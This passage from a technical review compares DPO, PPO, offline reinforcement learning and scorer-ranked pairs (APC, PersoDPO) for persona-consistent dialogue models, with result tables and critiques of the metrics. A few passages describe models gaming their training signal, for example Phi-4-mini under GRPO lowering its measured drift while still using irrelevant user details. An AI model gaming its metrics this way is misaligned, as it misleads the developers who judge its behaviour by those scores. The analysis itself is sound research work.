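Takayama and colleagues used β = 0.5, a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ (a tenth of the SFT rate) and at most three passes through the data. At this β, the optimum squares the ratio, so a reply that the persona makes twice as likely gets a fourfold boost, compared with 1,024-fold at the β = 0.1 used for PAL. The risk that the model talks about its persona constantly should therefore be smaller, though it remains.

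### Labels made from facts

The alternative approach trains a model on labels that mark whether a reply agrees with the persona. In the English experiments, the labels come from Dialogue NLI, a data set by Welleck and colleagues.

The labels for the training pairs were derived from triples rather than assigned pair by pair. Crowdworkers reduced each of PersonaChat's 10,832 persona sentences to a triple, such as (i, have_pet, dog) for "I have a pet dog". A program then attached that triple to utterances by people playing the persona if they used the same key word or similar wording. Pairs of sentences with the same triple count as entailment. Pairs whose triples clash count as contradictions, such as liking and disliking cooking, being short and being tall, or having three sisters and having four.

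This procedure takes little effort, but some of its labels are wrong. Three people checked each pair in the test set, and at least two of them agreed with the label for 12,376 of the 16,500 pairs, or 75%. The figure was 67% for contradictions made by replacing one value with another, such as "short" with "tall".

The data set comes with a ranking test for dialogue models. Each item has a persona, a history and 31 candidate replies, all written by people: the actual next reply, ten that express the same fact, ten that contradict it and ten chosen at random. The main measures are how often a model ranks the actual reply first and how often it ranks a contradictory one first. Because every item comes from a turn where the human stated a persona fact, the test can detect when a model contradicts its persona, but not when it mentions its persona too often.

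A classifier trained on these labels can reduce contradictions without further training of the dialogue model. Welleck and colleagues used one to rank contradictory candidates lower. On items about possessions, pets and family, contradictory first choices fell from 32.5% to 9.0%. In live conversations, the share of the model's turns that people marked as contradictory fell from 25% to 16%, after correcting for differences between raters. A generative model could use the same filter by sampling several replies for each turn, which would take more compute per reply. Any training method that needs an NLI classifier should be able to beat this simple reranking.

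### Reinforcement learning from consistency labels

Song and colleagues' consistency reward is the classifier's highest confidence that any persona line agrees with the reply, minus its highest confidence that any line contradicts it. Unlike the C score, this reward doesn't increase with the number of persona facts in the reply. It has a weight of 0.6 in the total reward, and the naturalness module has a weight of 0.4. That module is a second classifier that learns during training to tell human replies from the model's own.

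They used a plain policy gradient, an older and simpler method than PPO. To score each word before the reply was finished, they had the model complete the reply five times and averaged the rewards. They then tested the two rewards separately.

| Training | Consistent replies | Contradictory replies | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 13.2% | 12.1% | 34.5 |
| Naturalness reward | 14.0% | 11.3% | 32.3 |
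| Consistency reward | 17.1% | 7.2% | 41.3 |
| Both | 19.1% | 5.6% | 29.9 |
| Human replies | 48.0% | 1.2% | – |

The consistency reward alone reduced contradictions but made the model less fluent and more repetitive. With both rewards, fluency improved and contradictions fell further. Swapped-persona pairs contain rough equivalents of both signals, because a human wrote the chosen reply for the assigned persona, while a model wrote the rejected reply for a different one.

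Generating and scoring new replies throughout training is expensive. Shea and Yu (2023), in *Building Persona Consistent Dialogue Agents with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this by learning from existing human utterances. They matched Dialogue NLI with PersonaChat to get about 42,000 utterances, each with a reward of +1 if it agreed with a persona line or −1 if it contradicted one. They ignored neutral utterances. In one version of their method, VaRMI, consistent and contradictory utterances move the policy in the direction

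$$\sum_t \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t^{+})\qquad\text{and}\qquad -\sum_t \pi_\theta(y_t^{-})\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t^{-})$$

respectively, where each token's probability depends on the persona, the history and the tokens before it. The first expression is the SFT gradient. The second pushes a token down in proportion to its current probability, so the push fades as the token becomes unlikely. DPO's weight has a similar effect, but it applies to a whole pair and depends on the reference model. The other version, called GOLD after an earlier algorithm, weights the consistent utterances by their probability too.

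Shea and Yu trained the 3-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot 3, Meta's open chatbot. The first two columns below come from the ranking test. The last two are ratings from 1 to 5, corrected for differences between raters, by people who chatted with the model (30 for each version).

| Training | Actual reply chosen | Contradictory reply chosen | Quality | Persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 26.6% | 30.6% | 3.18 | 3.66 |
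| Online reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 31.2% | – | – |
| GOLD | 37.5% | 19.9% | 2.72 | 4.23 |
| VaRMI | 37.6% | 20.3% | 3.35 | 3.99 |

GOLD got the highest rating for representing its persona and the lowest for quality. Several users complained that it ignored them and talked about itself. One user asked a version playing a Catholic nurse who loves pizza how often it went to confession, and it replied, "Every time i eat pizza". The ranking test hardly distinguishes GOLD from VaRMI, so it misses much of what users noticed.

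GOLD also made the consistent utterances less likely, but less so than the contradictory ones. This resembles likelihood displacement in DPO. VaRMI made the consistent utterances more likely, as intended.

The poor result for online reinforcement learning is weak evidence against the approach, because Shea and Yu left out the naturalness module and took the reward from a classifier trained on general NLI data. Classifiers trained on other kinds of text can do badly on persona dialogue, as Welleck and colleagues found with one trained on image captions.

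All these methods depend on labelled dialogue data, which few languages have. Besides Dialogue NLI, *A Stack-Propagation Framework for Low-Resource Personalized Dialogue Generation* (2024) mentions KvPI, which labels replies against structured profiles, and DECODE, which labels contradictions within a conversation. Making a Japanese version of Dialogue NLI would mean writing a scheme of facts and paying people to annotate thousands of sentences. The swapped-persona method needs only Japanese persona dialogues. This advantage has shrunk now that an LLM judge can supply the reward for PPO in many languages, but the judge still has to score new replies throughout training.

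### The comparison with PPO

Takayama and colleagues followed Song and colleagues in rewarding their PPO baseline for agreement between reply and persona, using Dialogue NLI labels. The table shows the results for Qwen2 1.5B. Each win rate comes from GPT-4o's comparisons of the model's replies with those of a pool of 13 English systems.

| Training | GPT-4o win rate | Contradictory reply chosen |
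|---|---|---|
| SFT | 49.75% | 30.8% |
| SFT, then PPO | 49.63% | 21.9% |
| SFT, then DPO | 53.75% | 19.6% |

PPO achieved about four fifths of DPO's reduction in contradictions. If the test used all 542 dialogues that Shea and Yu count in it, the two methods differ by about a dozen dialogues, which could easily be chance. Still, this is a good result for DPO, because PPO's reward came from the same kind of label that defines a contradiction in the test, while DPO never used those labels.

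DPO's result is also close to the 19.9% and 20.3% that Shea and Yu got with labelled utterances, from almost the same starting point. The base models differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that swapped personas can replace the labels with little loss in performance.

PPO and DPO differ more clearly in their win rates. PPO's replies did no better than the SFT model's, although its contradictions in the ranking test had fallen by almost a third. One explanation, suggested by Song and colleagues' ablation, is that a model can become more consistent while the rest of its reply gets worse. Another is that choosing between ready-made replies is a different task from writing one. A model may learn to rank a contradiction lower even though it was unlikely to write it anyway.

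DPO's advantage over PPO was modest. GPT-4o did not compare the two directly, but their win rates against similar opponents, 53.75% for DPO and 49.63% for PPO, would imply that DPO beats PPO about 54% of the time, ignoring draws.

It is hard to draw a general conclusion about PPO from this comparison. Takayama and colleagues ran it only on Qwen2 1.5B and GPT-2 medium, their two smallest English models, and with one reward design. They list their settings for SFT and DPO but not for PPO, which is sensitive to its settings. A better reward or more tuning could change how the methods rank.

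### Larger models and Japanese

The DPO experiments covered six English models, the largest being Llama 2 13B, and six Japanese ones, including 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Sarashina2 and Swallow. Takayama and colleagues conclude that DPO generally makes replies more consistent and natural than SFT does. After SFT, Llama 2 13B already made fewer contradictory first choices than Qwen2 1.5B, but DPO still reduced them from 24.2% to 11.8%.

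Human evaluators preferred the DPO reply in 65 of 109 comparisons (59.63%), preferred the other reply in about 29, and called about 15 a draw. A split of 65 to 29 is very unlikely to be chance, so GPT-4o's preference for DPO isn't merely a quirk of that judge.

However, both the judge and the people had instructions to choose the reply that "better fulfills the persona and is preferable". That wording could favour a reply with more persona facts. Takayama and colleagues give an example from Llama 2 7B, whose persona has two brothers, grew up in Wisconsin and says nothing about dogs. When its partner asks whether it has dogs, the two versions reply:

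| Training | Reply |
|---|---|
| SFT | "no , i am allergic to dogs . i do have two brothers though ." |
| DPO | "i do not , i have two brothers ! i live in wisconsin ." |

The DPO version no longer invents an allergy, but it adds a second fact that nobody asked about. It also gets that fact slightly wrong, since growing up in Wisconsin doesn't mean living there now. Its C score would probably still be higher, though the SFT reply arguably works better as conversation.

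A Japanese example shows a clearer improvement. The character is a teenager who wants to be a make-up artist and hopes to travel the world. When the partner says they hope the dream comes true, the SFT version of Sarashina2 7B thanks them and asks what the partner's dream is. The DPO version thanks them and adds a relevant detail from the persona, saying it hopes to travel all over the world if the dream comes true.

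### What the swap contributes

Pairing a human reply with a machine-written one can teach the model to sound human without teaching it anything about the persona. Takayama and colleagues tested this by having Llama 2 13B write the rejected replies with the correct persona. The second factor in the formula above then equals 1, leaving only the difference between people and the model.

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) had already used this contrast for general training. Its method, SPIN, pairs human replies with replies from the model's previous version and repeats the process. The paper reports better benchmark results than DPO trained with additional GPT-4 preference data. If the model ever matched the human distribution exactly, the chosen and rejected replies would be indistinguishable and the pairs would provide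 no further training signal. With swapped personas, the replies would still differ in persona, so DPO would keep pushing the model to use its persona more than people do.

The results on the Dialogue NLI ranking test were as follows.

| Training of Llama 2 13B | Contradictory reply chosen | Actual reply chosen |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 24.2% | 31.7% |
| DPO, correct persona for rejected replies | 14.0% | No increase |
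| DPO, swapped persona for rejected replies | 11.8% | 41.7% |

Contradictions fell by 12.4 points with swapping and by 10.2 without it. The 2.2-point difference is again about a dozen dialogues if the test used all 542, and could be chance. The only clear effect of swapping was that the model chose the actual reply more often, by ten points.

Without swapping, then, the choices that had gone to contradictory candidates must have moved to other consistent candidates or to random ones. A model could do this by coming to prefer replies that say little about itself. With swapping, the model got better at picking the person's actual reply, which is closer to using the persona because the actual reply in this test always states a persona fact.

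Style alone is unlikely to explain the whole effect of the unswapped pairs. People wrote all 31 candidates, so a general preference for human-sounding text gives a model little help in choosing among them. The SFT model also sometimes contradicts a persona it can see, which people rarely do, so some of the unswapped pairs must have contained a real contradiction that the model could have learned from. Takayama and colleagues tested the unswapped version only on this ranking task, not on generated replies, so we don't know whether it wrote better conversation or only sounded more human.

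The swap adds a useful signal but leaves the stylistic difference in place. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a difference can do harm. Models trained for safety on chosen replies from people or stronger models, and rejected replies of their own, were less safe than models trained on pairs of their own replies, ranked by a reward model. When GPT-4o had written the chosen replies, the loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a linear classifier could separate chosen from rejected replies. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models learned superficial cues. Scores on general benchmarks hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at those would have missed the problem.

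Safety and persona consistency are different tasks, but the same check is easy to apply here. A developer could train a small classifier to tell chosen from rejected replies without showing it the persona or the history. If the classifier succeeds nearly every time, DPO can lower the loss without using the persona. A very fast fall in the training loss would be another warning sign.

One remedy is to have the same model rewrite both replies. *DRIFTLENS* (2026) does this with Claude Sonnet 4.7, in pairs meant to stop models from being distracted by an irrelevant persona. The rewriting reduces differences in style and length. But Claude is told to make the rejected reply vague, evasive or distracted by the persona, so a model trained on these pairs could learn only to avoid vagueness. For swapped personas, a simpler option would be to let the SFT model write both replies, as Ji and colleagues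 do when they withhold the persona. The pairs would then contain no human replies, so the model would lose anything it could still learn from them.

### When the model is too weak to write the rejected replies

The method failed on GPT-2 medium when that model generated its own rejected replies, but worked when a larger model generated them. Two rows of the published results for this experiment are identical, which may be a copying error, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

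A likely explanation is that GPT-2 medium often ignores its persona. If it gives the same vague answer with the cat owner's persona as with the dog owner's, swapping changes nothing, and the pair only contrasts a human's reply with a weak model's. A larger model would mention the dogs. If this is right, a developer can check for the problem before training by testing whether replies to the same history differ across personas.

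The repair changed only the rejected replies. Pan and colleagues found that the quality of rejected replies matters less than that of chosen ones, but here, as in PAL, the rejected replies probably determined whether the pairs contained any information about the persona.

Later work also suggests that a model's own replies aren't always the best ones to reject. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on programming and mathematics. They kept the chosen answers fixed and changed only the source of the rejected ones, all of which were wrong. Rejected answers from smaller models consistently gave better results than the model's own. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the success rate on programming problems was 63.3% when the rejected answers came from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 59.7% when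 they came from the original instruction-tuned model of the same size.

Their explanation is that a rejected answer is useful when it belongs to the right kind of task but the reference model was unlikely to write it. Among wrong answers from the same source, training with the less likely ones gave better results than training with the more likely ones (63.1% against 61.9% in the clearest case). When they moved rejected answers to unrelated problems, the answers still worked better than gibberish of the same length, by up to 1.3 points, so part of the benefit didn't depend on the answer matching its problem.

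A swapped-persona reply fits this description. "I have two dogs" is a sensible answer to a question about pets, but an unlikely one for a character with a cat. The larger model's replies may have helped GPT-2 medium partly for the same reason, although Cai and colleagues found the benefit with smaller models. In their tasks, however, a program can check whether the final answer is correct. Dialogue has no such test to reveal whether a persona model has learned to recognise another model's style instead of the wrong persona.

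## Pairs ranked by automatic scorers: APC and PersoDPO

Withholding or swapping the persona makes one reply worse by design, so nobody has to compare the two. A developer can instead sample several replies under ordinary conditions and let an automatic scorer rank them. The rejected replies contain mistakes the model really makes. Both replies can also come from the same model, which removes the difference in style between human and machine writing. But the labels are only as accurate as the scorer, which is a trained network much like the reward model that DPO was meant to eliminate.

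### A score that depends on the question

*Quantifying and Optimizing Global Faithfulness in Persona-driven Role-playing* (Peng and Shang, 2024) introduces the Active-Passive-Constraint (APC) score, which treats each persona line as a constraint on the reply. If the line is relevant to the user's question, the constraint is active and the reply should convey the line's information. Otherwise, the constraint is passive and the reply only has to avoid contradicting the line.

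The 2024 review *Recent Trends in Personalized Dialogue Generation* distinguishes consistency with the persona from coverage, which is how much of the persona appears in the reply. The C score used for PAL rewards coverage of every line of the persona, while APC rewards coverage mainly where the question calls for it.

For persona line $i$, let $\rho_i$ be the probability that the line is relevant to the question $q$. Let $e_i$ and $c_i$ be the NLI probabilities of entailment and contradiction between the line and the reply $y$. The APC score is the expected number of satisfied constraints:

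$$V_{\text{APC}}(q,y)=\sum_i\big[\rho_i e_i+(1-\rho_i)(1-c_i)\big].$$

A reply that is neutral towards every line earns $\sum_i(1-\rho_i)$. Peng and Shang subtract this amount to get a regularised score, which simplifies to

$$\Delta V_{\text{APC}}(q,y)=\sum_i\big[\rho_i e_i-(1-\rho_i)c_i\big].$$

Suppose that, for the question about dinner, the earlier persona's line "I am a vegetarian" has a relevance of 0.9 and "My favourite band is Maroon 5" has a relevance of 0.05. If the curry reply entails the first line with probability 0.9 and is neutral towards the second, the first line contributes $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times1=0.91$ and the second $0.05\times0+0.95\times1=0.95$. The other rows use the same invented relevance values and a probability of 0.9 wherever a reply supports or contradicts a line.

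| Reply | Vegetarian line | Maroon 5 line | APC | Regularised | C score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curry | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.86 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Curry, plus "I love Maroon 5" | 0.91 | 0.995 | 1.905 | 0.855 | 2 |
| Generic | 0.10 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Steak | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.96 | −0.09 | −1 |

The out-of-place remark about Maroon 5 doubles the C score but adds only 0.045 to APC. Using APC therefore greatly reduces the problem of replies that mention the persona at every opportunity, although it still doesn't penalise the remark.

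The last two rows show a weakness in APC. When a persona line is relevant, a reply gets credit only for entailing it, so a reply that ignores the line scores almost the same as one that contradicts it. APC ranks the curry reply well above the generic reply and the steak reply, but it barely separates those two, and they would tie if the relevance were exactly 1.

A guide to the project's code (KomeijiForce, 2024, *Koishi's Day 2024*) gives real scores for a video game character whose persona has two lines: she lives with her sister Satori, and she lives in Chireiden. She can give three replies when asked where she lives.

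| Reply | APC |
|---|---|
| "I live in Chireiden with my sister, Satori!" | 1.61 |
| "I live in Chireiden!" | 1.00 |
| "I live in Hakurei Shrine!" | 0.03 |

The second reply answers the question completely but loses 0.61 for leaving out the sister. APC therefore still gives higher scores to replies with more on-topic facts.

### How Peng and Shang built the scorer and the pairs

The scorer consists of two classifiers, one for relevance and one for NLI, each with about 300 million parameters. Peng and Shang distilled them from GPT-4, training the small models to reproduce its labels. GPT-4 wrote three questions about each persona line, along with replies that entailed the line, contradicted it or were neutral. It also labelled how the questions and replies related to other, randomly chosen lines. For the version used in evaluation, this produced 8,400 relevance examples and 18,900 NLI examples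 about Beethoven, Newton and Socrates.

On other characters, the classifiers agreed with GPT-4 on about 92% of both kinds of label. That is accurate enough for a short persona, but the errors add up over a long one. Martin Luther King's persona has 599 lines, taken from Wikipedia. If the classifier wrongly judged that a reply contradicted 1% of these lines, and those lines were irrelevant to the question, the score would fall by about 6 points. Such errors matter less when two replies to the same question share them, because they cancel out when the replies are compared.

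To build the preference pairs, Peng and Shang sampled two replies to each question and chose the one with the higher APC score. They started with 100 pairs per character and kept those whose scores differed by more than 0.2. In the invented example, this filter would discard the generic and steak replies, whose scores differ by only 0.09. But for King, an average difference of 0.0003 per line is enough to pass, so the filter probably removes few pairs.

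They trained a separate set of added weights for each character, going through the pairs ten times. To rank the pairs, they trained a separate scorer on each character's own persona lines, and they kept the Beethoven, Newton and Socrates scorer for evaluation. Song and colleagues took the same precaution, but it is less complete here because both scorers learned from GPT-4 and may share its mistakes. The published code offers ready-made classifiers to save money, and KomeijiForce recommends them. A developer who follows that advice and then evaluates with the same classifiers no longer has separate scorers for training and evaluation.

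### The loss in the paper and the loss in the experiment

In standard DPO, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen starting model. Peng and Shang describe it as a reward model and replace it with NLI probabilities. They use one DPO loss for active constraints and another for passive ones, weighted by relevance.

Suppose the NLI probabilities for the chosen and rejected replies are $a_w$ and $a_l$. Taken literally, the loss on one persona line would be

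$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid q)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid q)}-\beta\log\frac{a_w}{a_l}\right).$$

The starting model no longer appears in the loss, which is now a reference-free loss with a target margin, similar to SimPO's but without the correction for length. If $a_w=0.9$ and $a_l=0.01$, the policy has to make the chosen reply 90 times as probable as the rejected one to reach the point where a standard DPO pair begins. More confident scores would require a larger ratio.

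The paper's appendix describes a simpler procedure, which samples two replies, adds up each one's APC score over the whole persona and labels the higher-scoring one as chosen. KomeijiForce describes the same procedure. Each pair gets a single label, so the persona lines don't need separate losses. Peng and Shang therefore most likely ran standard DPO on APC-ranked pairs, which would make the formula with NLI probabilities a mistake in the write-up. The appendix is the better guide for reimplementing the method.

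### Results on Gemma 7B

Peng and Shang invented a guitarist (Alice), a professor (Bob) and a spy (Eve) so that the characters wouldn't be in the training data of the model, Gemma 1.1 7B. They gave Gemma either the whole persona or the five lines that a retrieval model ranked as most relevant to the question. Human evaluators scored the replies from 0 to 10.

| Character | Persona lines | Whole persona | Whole persona, DPO | Retrieval | Retrieval, DPO |
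|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 8 | 6.8 | 7.6 | 6.8 | 7.6 |
| Bob | 19 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 6.8 | 8.2 |
| Eve | 30 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 5.8 | 7.0 |

DPO helped in every case. But each character answered only ten questions, and the scale moves in steps of two, so Eve's gain from 5.8 to 7.0 is equivalent to six replies each moving up one step. The scale also measures much the same thing as APC, since a fully correct reply gets 8 if it leaves out a few details and 10 only if it includes all the important information. Nobody rated whether the replies sounded natural.

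The paper reports rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 between the small scorer and the human scores. These correlations compare the average scores of seven methods, so they show that APC ranks the methods in nearly the same order as people do. DPO requires correctly ranking two replies to the same question, which is harder, and averages over ten replies can't show whether the scorer does this.

For six famous figures, the only measure is the regularised APC score. The "name only" columns are for Gemma with no persona in its prompt.

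| Character | Persona lines | Name only | Name only, DPO | Retrieval | Retrieval, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spartacus | 77 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Hermione | 146 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Voldemort | 201 | 1.4 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Cleopatra | 374 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Caesar | 498 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.4 | 6.4 |
| Martin Luther King | 599 | 9.6 | 18.1 | 16.3 | 19.9 |
| Average | | 3.5 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 6.9 |

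With retrieval, DPO raised the average score from 5.7 to 6.9, but the scores for Spartacus and Cleopatra fell slightly, and King accounts for about half of the gain. Without him, the average rises from about 3.7 to 4.3. His scores are high partly because many of his 599 lines probably overlap, so one statement about civil rights can satisfy a dozen of them. Peng and Shang acknowledge that repeated information biases the score.

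King's improvement without a persona, from 9.6 to 18.1, can't come from learning 599 facts, because there were at most 100 training pairs. Gemma must already have encoded much of his biography, and DPO trained it to include more of that information in each reply. Longer replies would make room for more of it, and APC doesn't penalise length.

Peng and Shang repeated the experiment with nine more invented characters, including a Tang dynasty poet and a cat that talks to ghosts. With retrieval, DPO raised the score for all nine, whether the scorer was the small model or GPT-4. So the direction of the effect is fairly reliable, at least for single answers to interview questions.

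These results date from 2024. Among later persona methods, PAL and the method of Ji and colleagues build their pairs without a scorer, while PersoDPO combines several scorers. Evaluation has also moved beyond text. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026) gives models tasks in web browsers and desktop applications and checks whether the persona guides their choices when nobody mentions the relevant trait. An agent that writes well in character but orders meat for a vegan would fail this test. APC would miss the error because it evaluates only the words of a reply.

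### PersoDPO

*PersoDPO* (Afzoon, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) ranks replies from several models. Its data come from FoCus, a collection of 14,452 conversations about landmarks. To create FoCus, Jang, Lim and colleagues (*Call for Customized Conversation*, 2021) had crowdworkers invent a five-sentence persona and then write both sides of a conversation, using a Wikipedia article.

The persona in FoCus describes the user, and the machine has to adapt its answers to that person. Jang and colleagues give the example that few people would recommend Wolfgang's Steakhouse to a vegetarian asking for a restaurant in New York. Slightly more than half of the machine's answers in the data use only Wikipedia and no persona line, so there are also many turns where the reply should not use the persona.

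Afzoon and colleagues gave 1,500 training examples to six models: Qwen2 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. They scored each reply with four automatic metrics from Afzoon, Jamali and colleagues (2024), in *PersoBench*, an earlier benchmark by an overlapping group. Two of the metrics concern personalisation (the C score and a persona distance score, P) and two concern coherence (utterance entailment, UE, and Coh-UniEval). The total is

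$$S=\tfrac14\,(S_{\text{C}}+S_{\text{P}}+S_{\text{UE}}+S_{\text{Coh}})+w_1 s_{\text{length}}+w_2 s_{\text{format}}.$$

The last two terms reward replies for being the right length and for using the required JSON format, a standard way of labelling data for software. Length has twice the weight of format because strictly enforcing the format made the replies worse. The training set consists of the roughly 9,000 pairs with a clear difference in $S$.

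The printed loss again differs from the DPO loss. It multiplies $\beta\,(\log\pi_\theta(y_w)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l))$ by $\sigma(\Delta S)$, where $\Delta S$ is the difference in total score, and has no reference model or log-sigmoid. Minimising it would make the chosen reply less likely. With the sign reversed, it would resemble the unweighted objective that produced the repeated "when" in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, because $\sigma(\Delta S)$ doesn't shrink as the margin grows. But the team used a modified DPO trainer, and the published loss curve stays between 0 and 0.3, as a log-sigmoid loss could. They probably trained with DPO and gave more weight to pairs with a larger score difference.

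The evaluation used 1,000 validation examples from FoCus. The paper lists the trained model as "Qwen2 5B", probably a typo for 0.5B or 1.5B, since Qwen2 has no 5B model.

| Model | Coh-UniEval | C score | UE | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 0.37 | −0.31 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.53 | −0.23 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 | −0.22 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2 "5B", standard DPO | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
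| Qwen2 "5B", PersoDPO | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.44 |

PersoDPO did better than standard DPO on three metrics and worse on one. However, the standard DPO model learned from pairs in which the chosen reply had a valid format and the rejected one didn't. These labels contain no information about persona or coherence, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether PersoDPO improves on DPO. It mostly confirms that training on labels based on the four metrics raises scores on those metrics more than training on labels based on formatting does.

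PersoDPO uses the same four metrics to rank the training pairs and to evaluate the result, and it reports no human ratings. Afzoon and colleagues credit the improvement to the variety of models, but they report no ablations, so we don't know whether six models were better than one or which part of the score mattered. The results also omit the untrained version of the small model, so they don't directly measure what training changed.

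PersoDPO's loss in coherence looks serious. Afzoon and colleagues call its Coh-UniEval score slightly lower, but it scores 0.70 against the other trained model's 0.98, the largest difference between the two. The figures are in some doubt because the paper reports a standard deviation of 0.49 for the 0.98, and scores between 0 and 1 with that average can't have a standard deviation above 0.14. This may be a copying error, since the C score in the next column also has a standard deviation of 0.49.

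The average C score can hide contradictions too. A reply that supports one persona line and contradicts another gets 0, the same as a neutral reply. *Exploring Persona Sentiment Sensitivity in Personalized Dialogue Generation* therefore reports the percentage of contradictions alongside the C score. PersoDPO's C score has a standard deviation of 0.87, compared with 0.49 for standard DPO. If every reply scored −1, 0 or 1, these figures would imply that 30% of PersoDPO's replies had a negative score and 48% a positive one, compared with 9% and 15% for standard DPO. These percentages are rough, because a persona has five lines and some replies probably score outside that range. Still, PersoDPO quite possibly made the model both mention the persona more and contradict it more.

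The negative averages for the untrained models are also suspicious, because general-purpose models with the whole persona in their prompt averaged about 0.9 on PersonaChat in Shin and colleagues' tests. On FoCus, a classifier has to match a persona line such as "I want to visit Singapore" with a reply about what "you" want. If it was trained on dialogues in which people describe themselves, it may misclassify many such replies, and PersoDPO would have trained on those errors.

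### Scoring before training and rewarding during it

APC avoids a learned reward model only in the sense that the DPO loss contains no separate scorer. Two trained networks score each reply, and DPO then makes high-scoring replies more likely. The networks therefore serve as a reward model, though without reinforcement learning. PAL used its classifier only to decide when to stop training, whereas APC's scores determine what the model learns.

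The scorer can be slow because scoring finishes before training starts, whereas PPO scores replies during training. verl-omni's *DPO Training*, the manual for a training library, describes loading finished pairs from a file that also stores both replies' scores. KomeijiForce estimates that building 100 pairs for a character with 100 persona lines takes about an hour.

Scoring in advance also makes it harder for the policy to exploit the scorer. Suppose one reply in 10,000 contains an odd phrase that the scorer greatly overrates. Peng and Shang sampled 200 replies per character, so the chance of seeing the phrase is about 2%. With one reply to each of the 31,000 prompts InstructGPT used for PPO, the chance is about 95%, and PPO would then make the phrase more common in later replies, which the scorer would overrate again. The risk is in between when new pairs are generated in several rounds,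 as Yi-Lightning's developers did.

DPO learns a scorer's systematic errors. If the scorer always favours replies with more facts, for example, DPO teaches the model to add facts. If the scorer instead picks the wrong reply at random one time in ten, DPO still learns the right preference, but more weakly. The model can also take a preference too far, because a fixed scorer's labels don't limit how much DPO widens the margin between the chosen and rejected replies.

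A developer can therefore learn more from reading a sample of the pairs than from the training curves. Before any training, they can see whether people often disagree with the labels or whether the chosen replies are nearly always longer. The final evaluation should use human judges or a measure that was not used to rank the pairs. Peng and Shang did this for their three small characters, but PersoDPO did not.

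### Training models to ignore irrelevant details

*DRIFTLENS* compares the two uses of a scorer directly. It concerns assistants that remember facts about their users, such as age, occupation or appearance, and let those facts influence answers to unrelated questions. Its aim is the opposite of PersoDPO's, because the model should learn to leave these details out.

The researchers measure this by assigning each reasoning step in an answer to one of 11 categories of values. They then align the resulting sequence with that of an answer given without the user's details. The drift score is the number of mismatches divided by the length of the longer sequence, so 0 means no change. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to ask a neighbour if her children were adopted. The model's three steps all concern cultural respect, and it answers yes. When the prompt adds that the user is conventionally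 attractive, all three steps concern emotional connection and the answer becomes no, giving a drift score of 1.

For DPO, a judge model rated ten candidate answers to each question. A chosen answer had to get the top helpfulness rating, not be distracted by the user's details, and state that those details were irrelevant. An answer that ignored the details without saying so could not be the chosen one, and could be used as the rejected one if its helpfulness rating was below the maximum. Training on these pairs therefore teaches the model to comment on irrelevant details, though a user might prefer it just to answer the question.

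The online method was GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a form of reinforcement learning without a value model. The policy generates four answers to a question, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The reward favoured low drift and correct formatting. The ranges below cover two versions of each method. The last two columns give the percentage-point change in the share of answers that human annotators considered undistracted.

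| Model | Drift before | Drift, DPO | Drift, GRPO | Undistracted, DPO | Undistracted, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.309 | 0.223–0.224 | 0.186–0.261 | +12.3 | +13.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.249 | 0.234–0.247 | 0.215–0.229 | +6.9 | −15.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.242 | 0.204–0.222 | 0.224–0.229 | +3.3 | +2.0 |

GRPO reduced Phi-4-mini's measured drift more than DPO did, but people found the model's answers distracted much more often than before. *DRIFTLENS* attributes this to over-optimising for perceived helpfulness, yet the reward had no term for helpfulness. A simpler explanation is that the model learned to produce the right sequence of categories while still using the irrelevant details. This can happen, as the adoption example shows. After training, all three steps are about cultural respect again and the drift is 0, but the answer speculates about how the user's attractiveness might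 have prompted the question.

DPO avoided this failure here, though its success depended on how the pairs were prepared. When a stronger model rewrote both answers in a common format, drift was about 0.1 lower for Gemma and 0.09 lower for Phi than after training on the original answers. If the other settings were the same, training on the original pairs would have left both models with more drift than before training. DPO also made all three models follow slightly fewer instructions in a general test.

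The same idea could help persona models that talk about themselves too much. For the question about dinner, the chosen reply would mention only the curry, and the rejected one would also mention Maroon 5. APC can't supply such pairs, because it gives the second reply a slightly higher score. A developer would have to add the irrelevant fact to the rejected reply, and match the lengths of the two replies so that the model doesn't just learn to write less.

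## Simulated patients and personality profiles: Eeyore, PsyAgent and SimAI

APC and PersoDPO check replies against facts about the persona, such as being a vegetarian. Other personas are psychological profiles that describe a character's mood, beliefs and manner. For example, a trainee counsellor might ask a simulated client with severe depression how the week has been. "Not sure" could be a faithful reply, although it mentions nothing in the profile and would have a C score of 0. A cheerful answer that lists all the right symptoms could be much less faithful. Deciding which of two replies is better therefore takes more judgement, and Eeyore, PsyAgent and SimAI each get that judgement from a different source.

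### Eeyore: changing the profile

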